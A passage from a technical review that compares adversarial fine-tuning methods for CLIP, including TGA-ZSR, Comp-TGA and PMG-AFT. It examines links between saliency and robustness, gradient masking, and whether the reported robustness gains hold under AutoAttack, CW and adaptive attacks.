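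The advantage of captions also shrinks in a larger model. On ViT-L/14, average robust accuracy across 12 datasets was 24.66% for QT-AFT, 25.53% for FARE and 24.95% for TeCoA. PCAM again has a large effect on the average, and without it QT-AFT leads FARE, 24.3% to 23.5%. Clean accuracy improved more clearly, from 54.54% to 57.18%. Waseda and colleagues used published weights for the two baselines at this size, so differences in training may explain some of the gap in either direction.

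They also tested TGA-ZSR on ViT-B/16. It reached 31.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.3% on the other datasets, compared with 22.4% for FARE. Aligning a text-guided map therefore did much worse than matching image embeddings in this test. The result may be unreliable, though. TGA-ZSR's accuracy on clean images was 83.9% on Caltech-256 but 15.1% on Caltech-101, which contains similar photographs of objects, so something may have gone wrong in the run. Its sensitivity to the loss weights could also have hurt it on a new training set.

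### Saliency and robustness in classifiers without text

Researchers noticed a link between saliency maps and robustness in ordinary image classifiers before anyone aligned CLIP's maps. The gradient maps of adversarially trained networks tend to show a recognisable object, while those of standard networks look like noise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues explained why with a simple linear case in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019).

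Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. An attacker who adds e to the image reaches the boundary when w·(x + e) = 0, so the change must satisfy w·e = −w·x. The size of w·e can't exceed ‖w‖‖e‖, which gives

‖e‖ ≥ |w·x| / ‖w‖

The attacker achieves this minimum by moving along w or against it, depending on the sign of the score. The distance to the boundary is therefore |w·x|/‖w‖, which equals ‖x‖·|cos δ|, where δ is the angle between the image x and w. The gradient of the score is w, so w is the saliency map. For an image of a given length, the classifier is most robust when its map points in the same direction as the image.

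The table shows this calculation for a two-pixel image, x = (3, 4), whose length is 5. The last column gives the distance when each pixel may change by up to ε, the kind of limit that CLIP attacks use. The score can then change by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), so the distance is |w·x|/(|w₁| + |w₂|).

| Map w | cos δ | Distance, total length of the change | Distance, largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
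| (3, 4) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.57 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 4.80 | 3.43 |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| (4, −2.9) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

With w = (1, 0), for example, the attacker has to reduce the first pixel to zero, which moves the image to (0, 4). With w = (4, −2.9), a tiny change is enough because the two pixels' contributions nearly cancel out. The last column shows that the link depends on how the attack is measured. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the most robust map in the table is (0, 1), even though (3, 4) matches the image perfectly.

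Etmann and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a map matches the image, whereas in TGA-ZSR it means how well the map of an attacked image matches the map of a clean one. In the linear case, the gradient is w for every image, so no attack can change the map. A very fragile model can therefore have a perfectly stable gradient map. All five classifiers in the table would have a map-alignment loss of zero, including the one that fails after a change of 0.08.

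The link also weakens when the score includes a constant. If the score is w·x − 24 with w = (3, 4), the map still matches the image perfectly, but the score is only 25 − 24 = 1 and the distance falls from 5 to 0.2. Networks with ReLU activations have many such constants. Etmann and colleagues showed that a score in these networks equals the image times its gradient plus a remainder from the constants. From this they derived upper bounds on a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. By this estimate, a network whose map matches the image poorly can't be very robust unless the remainder is large. A good match doesn't guarantee robustness, though, because the estimate has no matching lower bound.

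To test the link, they trained networks with different penalties on the size of the loss gradient, to make them robust to different degrees. They fine-tuned ResNet50 on ImageNet and trained 16 models on MNIST's handwritten digits, then created 1,000 adversarial examples for each model. On ImageNet, the median match between map and image rose with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off. The experiment varied robustness and measured the maps, so it doesn't show that training for better maps would make a network robust.

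*Learning Adversarially Robust Representations* (2020) reports a similar pattern for features that a network learns without class labels. Maps from the robust features look less noisy on CIFAR-10, but the evidence is a set of example images. The paper describes the earlier evidence for the link as holding "at least in some synthetic settings".

### Training vision-only classifiers on their attributions

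Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, worked on something closer to TGA-ZSR. They trained classifiers to keep their attributions stable under attack, using integrated gradients (IG). IG follows a path from the clean image x to a changed image x′, adds up the derivatives along the way, and gives each pixel a share of the change in the output. The shares always add up to the whole change. The training loss is

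ℓ(x) + λ · max size( IG(x, x′) )

where ℓ is the classification loss, the attributions explain the change in ℓ, and the maximum is over all changed images within the attack radius.

The choice of "size" matters a lot. If it is the plain sum of the attributions, it equals ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). With λ = 1, the two ℓ(x) terms cancel and the formula becomes max ℓ(x′), which is ordinary adversarial training. In that sense, adversarial training already restrains the attributions, but only weakly, because positive and negative attributions can cancel. If one pixel contributes +0.6 and another −0.5, the sum is 0.1 but the sum of absolute values is 1.1, so a loss based on absolute values penalises the change much more.

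Chen and colleagues proved that training for robust predictions and training for robust attributions are equivalent for a one-layer network. The worst attack on a linear score moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so each pixel's share of the increase is positive or zero, and no shares cancel. This result is consistent with the example of the fragile linear classifier with a constant map, because IG includes the size of the change in the loss, while a plain gradient map of the score doesn't.

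In deeper networks the two goals differ, and Chen and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, traffic signs and flowers show roughly how. In one flower image, Ghorbani and colleagues' attack left only 0.1% of the top 1,000 pixels in place for a normally trained model, compared with 58.8% and 60.1% for two models trained on their attributions. All three models still classified the flower correctly.

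Robust accuracy improved much less than the stability of the attributions. Chen and colleagues describe robust accuracy as comparable to that of adversarial training and sometimes better, while the attributions were consistently more stable. They also note that the attribution term was still much larger than the classification loss when training stopped, so better optimisation might have achieved more. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020), a later method, likewise presents attributional robustness as an extension of the goal of adversarial training.

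TGA-ZSR's reported gain of 12.5 points looks surprisingly large by comparison. This may be because part of the gain comes from preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining. A classifier trained from scratch on traffic signs has no pretraining to preserve.

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) makes the bolder claim, in its title, that interpretability itself helps a classifier resist attacks. Map alignment rests on a similar hope, but this claim is about classifiers without text.

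### Using saliency maps to make training images

*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020) uses a saliency map in place of an attack, which takes less compute, rather than aligning the map with anything. The method changes each colour value of a training image by 8/255. The directions of these changes are random early in training, and later they increasingly oppose the saliency map of the true class, which should lower that class's score.

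The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 under five-step PGD. The saliency maps in both rows come from an adversarially trained ResNet-10.

| Training | Robust at 1/255 (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.71 | 0.28 |
| Random noise | 61.23 | 2.56 |
| Saliency maps | 63.33 | 3.69 |
| PGD | 77.89 | 61.18 |
| PGD and random noise | 82.23 | 55.04 |
| PGD and saliency maps | 80.72 | 62.49 |

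Random noise produces most of the gain that saliency maps produce on their own. At 4/255, the maps score 1.13 points higher than noise, while PGD training alone reaches 61.18%. Adding the best set of maps to PGD training raises this by 1.5 points, to 62.68%. At 1/255, adding noise to PGD training helps more than adding these maps.

Mangla and colleagues conclude that better saliency maps make models more robust, but their evidence fits another explanation at least as well. The useful maps in this comparison came from networks that had already gone through adversarial training, so they may have passed on some of the effect of that training. Maps from normally trained networks could do serious harm. With one such set, robust accuracy at 1/255 fell to 10.87%, compared with 47.71% for ordinary training.

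For Tiny-ImageNet, the method used bounding boxes instead of computed maps. Late in training, this darkens everything inside the box by 8/255 and brightens everything outside it. Robust accuracy at 1/255 was 9.79%, compared with 9.45% for random noise and 18.91% for PGD training. The method's strongest result came from a small set of flower photographs with hand-drawn outlines, where PGD training with the outlines reached 78.67% at 1/255, compared with 73.52% for PGD training with noise. These tests all used few attack steps, and a stronger attack might shrink the differences.

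### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares an aligned image-text model with an aligned vision-only model of the same size, trained on the same images and tested with the same attack. A fair comparison would be difficult because the vision-only model would have to learn from all of CLIP's original training images without their captions.

The maps would be easier to match. A vision-only classifier has a weight vector for each class, which can take the place of the text embedding. Multiplying the patch vectors by this weight vector gives a map of the same form as the text-guided one, so researchers could apply the same two map losses to both models.

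Testing would be even harder, since a vision-only model can't classify new categories from their names. Researchers could easily compare the two models on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, but for the other datasets they would have to give both models labelled images of each class, and the result would no longer measure zero-shot robustness. The easier experiment of replacing TGA-ZSR's text embeddings with average image embeddings avoids this problem, because the finished model would still be CLIP and could use class sentences at test time.

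## Whether the gains hold under stronger attacks

TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA beat PMG-AFT by 9.58 and 11.95 points in tests with PGD, which relies on the model's gradients. Under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, the three methods are within a point of each other. The two map methods may therefore be less robust than the PGD results suggest. But Yu and colleagues retrained both with different loss weights before running AutoAttack, so some or all of the narrowing of the gap may come from the retraining.

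### How gradients can mislead an attack

Gradient masking occurs when a model looks robust because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. Adversarial images still exist within the perturbation radius, but PGD doesn't find them.

For example, suppose the margin by which "dog" leads "cat" depends on one pixel value:

m(z) = 0.02 − 0.03z + 0.005 · sin(20z)

Here z is the change to the pixel as a fraction of the attack radius, from −1 to 1, and the attacker wants the margin m below zero. The margin falls overall as z rises, and at z = 1 it is −0.005, so the model answers "cat". But at the clean image, z = 0, the small ripple makes the slope +0.07, so PGD lowers z. With a step as long as the radius, it lands on z = −1, where the margin is 0.045. The slope there is still positive, so PGD stays at z = −1 however many steps it takes and misses the successful attack at z = 1.

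Gradients can also vanish. If the true class leads every other class by 0.15 in cosine similarity, CLIP's temperature turns that into a lead of 15 before the softmax, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to roughly e⁻¹⁵, or 0.0000003. The derivatives for single pixels can be even smaller. If they round to zero, their sign is zero, and PGD leaves those pixels unchanged. Waseda and colleagues report that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers were significantly stronger than the same attacks with 16-bit numbers, which round small values to zero sooner.

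*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several signs that an attack is failing. An attack without gradients may do better than one with them, a single step may do better than many, or random changes within the radius may fool the model where PGD failed. Another sign is that accuracy levels off above zero as the radius grows without limit. It should fall to zero, because the attacker can then replace the whole image.

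Even a defence that withstands an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence, can fail against another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

### PGD and AutoAttack at a radius of 1/255

The table gives average robust accuracy over the 16 datasets, in per cent, from Yu and colleagues.

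| Method | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 4.90 | 0.09 | 4.81 |
| FT-Clean | 7.05 | 0.25 | 6.80 |
| FT-Adv | 28.83 | 28.28 | 0.55 |
| TeCoA | 28.06 | 26.55 | 1.51 |
| PMG-AFT | 32.51 | 30.78 | 1.73 |
| TGA-ZSR | 42.09 | 30.77 | 11.32 |
| Comp-TGA | 44.46 | 31.41 | 13.05 |

Without the three datasets that are poor tests of zero-shot robustness, Comp-TGA's lead over PMG-AFT shrinks from 12.41 points under PGD to 0.19 under AutoAttack. TGA-ZSR goes from 10.01 points ahead of PMG-AFT to 0.37 behind.

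The first two rows show that this PGD is a weak test. Neither model has a defence, yet PGD leaves undefended CLIP with 26.11% accuracy on STL-10 and FT-Clean with 40.00%. AutoAttack reduces these to 0.03% and 0.91%. PGD fails on CLIP mostly on STL-10 and the two Caltech datasets, where CLIP is very accurate and probably confident, so vanishing gradients could be the cause. The step size may also contribute, because it equals the radius, which prevents PGD from making finer adjustments.

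The AutoAttack column is also questionable, because FARE, which the table leaves out, scores higher under AutoAttack (19.78%) than under PGD (18.25%). On Tiny-ImageNet the difference is nearly five points. An image counts toward the AutoAttack score only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so a higher score than under PGD is very unlikely if both figures describe the same model tested in the same way.

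### The two columns describe different models

Yu and colleagues report changing the TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA models before testing them with AutoAttack. They lowered β, the weight of the loss that keeps the map of a clean image close to the original CLIP's, from 0.05 to 0.009 in TGA-ZSR and from 0.10 to 0.07 in Comp-TGA. They made the same change to TGA-ZSR in their 2024 paper.

This matters because TGA-ZSR's accuracy under PGD depends heavily on β. In the table, the weight of the other map loss is 0.08 throughout, and a dash means neither paper reports the figure.

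| β | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | – | 30.77 |
| 0.03 | 31.58 | – |
| 0.04 | 37.28 | – |
| 0.05 | 42.09 | – |

No model in the table has both figures, but another run comes close. With weights of 0.10 and 0.01, TGA-ZSR scored 31.43% under PGD and 50.69% on clean images. The model used for AutoAttack scored 50.42% on clean images, so its accuracy under PGD was probably also about 31%. If so, its accuracy was less than a point lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, about the same drop as for FT-Adv. The model shows little sign of gradient masking, but it has no lead over PMG-AFT under PGD.

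Comp-TGA seems to change just as abruptly. Its clean accuracy is 55.29% at β = 0.09 but 48.94% at 0.07. The large leads therefore come from models with a higher β than those used for the AutoAttack figures.

So the 11.32-point difference for TGA-ZSR doesn't measure AutoAttack's effect on a single model, and it can't establish that gradient masking explains the 42.09% score. But there is also no evidence that the model with that score withstands AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack on the model with β = 0.05 would largely settle the question.

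When asked whether the new weights damage clean accuracy, Yu and colleagues added the retrained models' clean accuracies to their appendix. They say they chose the new weights the same way as the old ones, using PGD on held-out training images. This is hard to reconcile with the validation results in their earlier paper, where lowering β from 0.05 to 0.04 cut robust accuracy under PGD from 64.01% to 47.25%. A search for the best accuracy under PGD should have led back to the old weights. I suspect the old weights did worse under AutoAttack, but I can't confirm this from the papers.

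The retrained models match PMG-AFT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and have higher clean accuracy, at 50.42% for TGA-ZSR and 48.94% for Comp-TGA against 46.60% for PMG-AFT. This fits the earlier finding that the training loss on clean images limits forgetting. The share of correct answers that survive the attack is no higher, at roughly 61% for TGA-ZSR and 64% for Comp-TGA against 66% for PMG-AFT.

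### Other attacks at the same radius

Yu and colleagues ran three other attacks. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses a loss that is based on the margin between classes and doesn't vanish when the model is confident. APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, is a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size. The third is an adaptive attack they designed.

| Method | CW (%) | Adaptive attack (%) | APGD (%) |
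|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 3.64 | – | 0.41 |
| FT-Adv | 28.43 | 27.50 | 28.77 |
| TeCoA | 27.16 | 28.06 | 27.57 |
| PMG-AFT | 31.07 | 29.82 | 31.40 |
| TGA-ZSR | 41.24 | 39.55 | 31.86 |
| Comp-TGA | 44.42 | 42.40 | 32.45 |

The CW results are some evidence in favour of the map methods. The CW test used the same loss weights as the PGD test and gave almost the same accuracy, so vanishing cross-entropy gradients can't easily explain the methods' lead. However, undefended CLIP still had 13.50% accuracy on Caltech-101 and 10.59% on STL-10 under CW, so this version of the attack was weak too.

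The adaptive attack on TGA-ZSR looks for the image x′ within the radius that maximises

τ · log Σₙ≠ₘ exp(sₙ / τ) − sₘ + λ · ‖A(x′) − A₀(x)‖

Here sₙ is the attacked image's similarity to the sentence for class n, and m is the true class. The logarithm term is a smooth version of the highest similarity among the wrong classes. If the true class is "dog" with a similarity of 0.29, the wrong classes are "cat" at 0.26 and "goldfish" at 0.22, and τ is 0.01, this term equals 0.2602. Subtracting 0.29 gives −0.0298, which the attacker tries to make positive. The last term rewards moving the attacked image's map away from the original CLIP's map of the clean image, whereas TGA-ZSR trains the model to keep these maps close.

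The attack on Comp-TGA uses the complementary map instead. In the attack on PMG-AFT, the last term is the divergence between the class probabilities of the clean and attacked images. The attack on FT-Adv omits the last term. The "adaptive" attack on TeCoA is ordinary PGD, and its scores are identical to those in the PGD table on every dataset.

This attack looks much weaker than AutoAttack against a map method, since TGA-ZSR scores 39.55% under it and 30.77% under AutoAttack. But it isn't weak in general, because FT-Adv and PMG-AFT score slightly lower under it than under AutoAttack. The retraining could explain the difference. A model that scores only about 31% under PGD is unlikely to score 39.55% here, so the adaptive attack was probably run on the model with the original weights.

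The result would be more reassuring if part of the attack didn't use gradients. If PGD fails because TGA-ZSR's gradients are misleading, this attack could fail for the same reason. The map term may also weaken the attack. X-Shift showed that an attacker can change a map while keeping the label, so some of the allowed pixel changes may alter the map without making the answer wrong. A run with λ set to zero would test this, but Yu and colleagues don't report one, nor do they give the values of λ and τ.

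The APGD results are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify the loss weights for that test, but they don't support a ten-point lead under a strong attack with either the original or the AutoAttack weights. If the test used the original weights, a better choice of step size lowered TGA-ZSR's accuracy by 10.23 points and PMG-AFT's by only 1.11, so PGD had greatly overestimated TGA-ZSR's robustness. If it used the AutoAttack weights, the result matches the estimate of about 31% under PGD, but the original model wasn't tested.

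Yu and colleagues conclude from the adaptive attack that the gains are "systematic rather than arising from overfitting to specific attack algorithms". They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they describe the improvement under AutoAttack as limited and acknowledge that the adaptive attacks may need refinement to reveal the models' true vulnerability.

### A defence that fails only under AutoAttack

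*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduces test-time counterattack (TTC), which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. For each image, TTC uses the image encoder to compute a second small change to the image, meant to counteract the attacker's. The main tests used 10-step PGD attacks, and tests with CW attacks are in an appendix.

Yu and colleagues tested TTC at 1/255, where it scored 41.14% under PGD, 39.41% under CW and 6.97% under AutoAttack. On food photographs, it fell from 61.13% under PGD to 5.05% under AutoAttack. TTC involves no training, so a change in loss weights can't explain the drop.

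The CW result for TGA-ZSR is less reassuring because, in the same set of tests, a defence could score about 40% under both PGD and CW and then lose most of that under AutoAttack. The paper doesn't specify whether each attack took TTC's counterattack into account, which could affect the results a lot.

TGA-ZSR might not fall as far as TTC, because it trains on attacked images, as FT-Adv does, and FT-Adv loses almost nothing under AutoAttack. Even the retrained TGA-ZSR keeps 30.77%, more than four times TTC's score.

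TTC's main advantage is its clean accuracy of 62.73%. To compare the trade-offs, Yu and colleagues average each method's accuracy under the three attacks and on clean images, which gives 37.56% for TTC, 42.64% for TGA-ZSR and 43.93% for Comp-TGA. But for the map methods, these averages combine the AutoAttack accuracy of the retrained models with the higher clean accuracy of the original ones, so no single model achieved all four results. TTC takes much longer to classify an image because it computes a counterattack for each one.

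### Attacks with a larger radius

All the models in the next table were trained at 1/255. LAAT, another form of adversarial fine-tuning, first spreads the classes' text embeddings further apart. The figures, from Yu and colleagues, are average robust accuracy in per cent under PGD.

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 4.90 | 3.25 | 2.81 | 2.42 |
| FT-Clean | 7.05 | 5.93 | 5.66 | 5.42 |
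| FT-Adv | 28.83 | 16.65 | 5.72 | 2.20 |
| LAAT | 28.02 | 17.24 | 10.27 | 8.49 |
| PMG-AFT | 32.51 | 19.64 | 5.65 | 0.82 |
| TGA-ZSR | 42.09 | 11.48 | 7.49 | 5.95 |
| Comp-TGA | 44.46 | 15.20 | 9.96 | 8.61 |

Doubling the attack radius from 1/255 to 2/255 reverses the order. Both map methods now do worse than PMG-AFT and even worse than FT-Adv, which has no map loss. TGA-ZSR keeps only 27% of the robust accuracy it had at 1/255, whereas PMG-AFT keeps 60%. TGA-ZSR's protection therefore hardly extends beyond 1/255, the radius used in its training.

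At 4/255 the order changes again, and LAAT and Comp-TGA lead. But FT-Clean, which has no defence, does as well as PMG-AFT, so differences of a few points mean little here. FT-Clean's accuracy barely changes between 2/255 and 8/255, though an effective attack would have brought it close to zero. This is one of the warning signs, and because it appears in an undefended model, the problem lies at least partly in the attack.

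As the attack radius grows, the accuracy of both TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA falls steeply and then levels off. At 8/255 on STL-10, Comp-TGA still scores 41.28%, while PMG-AFT scores 3.98%. LAAT, which doesn't use map alignment, scores 55.33%, so the plateau isn't unique to map alignment. Testing with AutoAttack at the larger radii would show how much of this accuracy remains under a stronger attack.

The number of attack steps is also somewhat unclear. The 2024 paper describes the larger-radius attacks as two-step PGD, but its averages across radii use the 100-step results at 1/255. Those averages put TGA-ZSR 1.18 points ahead of PMG-AFT, which hides how far TGA-ZSR trails at 2/255.

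Comp-TGA appears to hold up better in an object-detection test at 8/255, but the test's score depends on the positions of boxes, which the attack couldn't change. A separate network proposed the boxes in COCO photographs, and CLIP labelled the contents of each one. The attack changed only the cropped images that CLIP received. The average overlap between predicted and true boxes fell only from 0.4689 to 0.4612, but this score can stay high even if CLIP labels many boxes wrongly.

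### Tests by other researchers

Some later papers reuse the published figures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports an average gain of two points over earlier methods under AutoAttack, but it takes the results for TGA-ZSR and the other baselines from the 2024 paper. Its comparison therefore can't show whether those results hold up.

Waseda and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR themselves, on ImageNet with ViT-B/16. Besides the AutoAttack results described earlier, their appendix gives results under 10-step PGD and CW. The table shows averages in per cent over 16 other datasets, all at 4/255.

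| Attack | PMG-AFT | FARE | TGA-ZSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 25.48 | 25.55 | 15.81 |
| CW | 24.63 | 23.44 | 0.16 |
| AutoAttack | 23.6 | 22.4 | 10.3 |

Compared with PGD, CW lowers the robust accuracy of the other methods by only a point or two, but it removes nearly all of TGA-ZSR's. TGA-ZSR's clean accuracy is almost the same in the PGD and CW tests, 56.33% and 56.62%, so both tests probably used the same model. If so, adversarial images existed for almost every photograph that the model still classified correctly under PGD, and PGD failed to find them. This is the clearest sign that PGD can overestimate the robustness of a model trained with TGA-ZSR.

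The AutoAttack result is inconsistent with the other two. AutoAttack should be at least about as strong as CW, yet it left TGA-ZSR with 10.3% accuracy. The clean accuracies in that table also differ, with 83.4% on ImageNet instead of about 70%, so the table may describe another model. Waseda and colleagues ran AutoAttack with only two of its loss functions and on 1,000 images per dataset, which could explain a small part of the difference.

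The comparison may also have been unfair to TGA-ZSR. Waseda and colleagues used its published code and settings, which were designed for Tiny-ImageNet and a radius of 1/255. They acknowledge that changing the dataset hurt its performance, but they don't say whether they raised its training radius to 4/255. If they didn't, a poor result is unsurprising, since Yu and colleagues' own model scored only 7.49% at 4/255.

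Cui and colleagues got much better results in the AGFT paper. They also trained on ImageNet, but matched the training radius to the test radius. At 1/255, TGA-ZSR scored 55.07% on clean images, 40.84% under 20-step PGD and about 40% under both CW and AutoAttack. AutoAttack lowered the score by about a point at most compared with PGD, so this model shows no obvious gradient masking. PMG-AFT scored slightly higher under PGD, at 41.66%.

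TGA-ZSR did better in their tests at larger radii. Trained and tested at 2/255, it kept about 31% accuracy under each attack. At 4/255 it kept about 20%, well ahead of PMG-AFT and TeCoA. The model trained at 1/255 was again less robust outside its training radius, falling to 10.30% at the largest radius tested.

A TGA-ZSR encoder also did far better than undefended CLIP in the LLaVA tests by Liu, Gui and colleagues, so TGA-ZSR can produce real robustness. But other researchers haven't reproduced its ten-point lead over PMG-AFT at 1/255.

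Yu and colleagues didn't reproduce the gain either when they changed the training data to 100 ImageNet classes in 2024. Under 100-step PGD, TGA-ZSR averaged 24.74% across 16 datasets and PMG-AFT averaged 23.93%. This lead comes from the tissue-slide dataset, on which TGA-ZSR scored 37.09% and PMG-AFT 17.88%. Averaged over the other 15 datasets, PMG-AFT is slightly ahead, at 24.33% to 23.92%.
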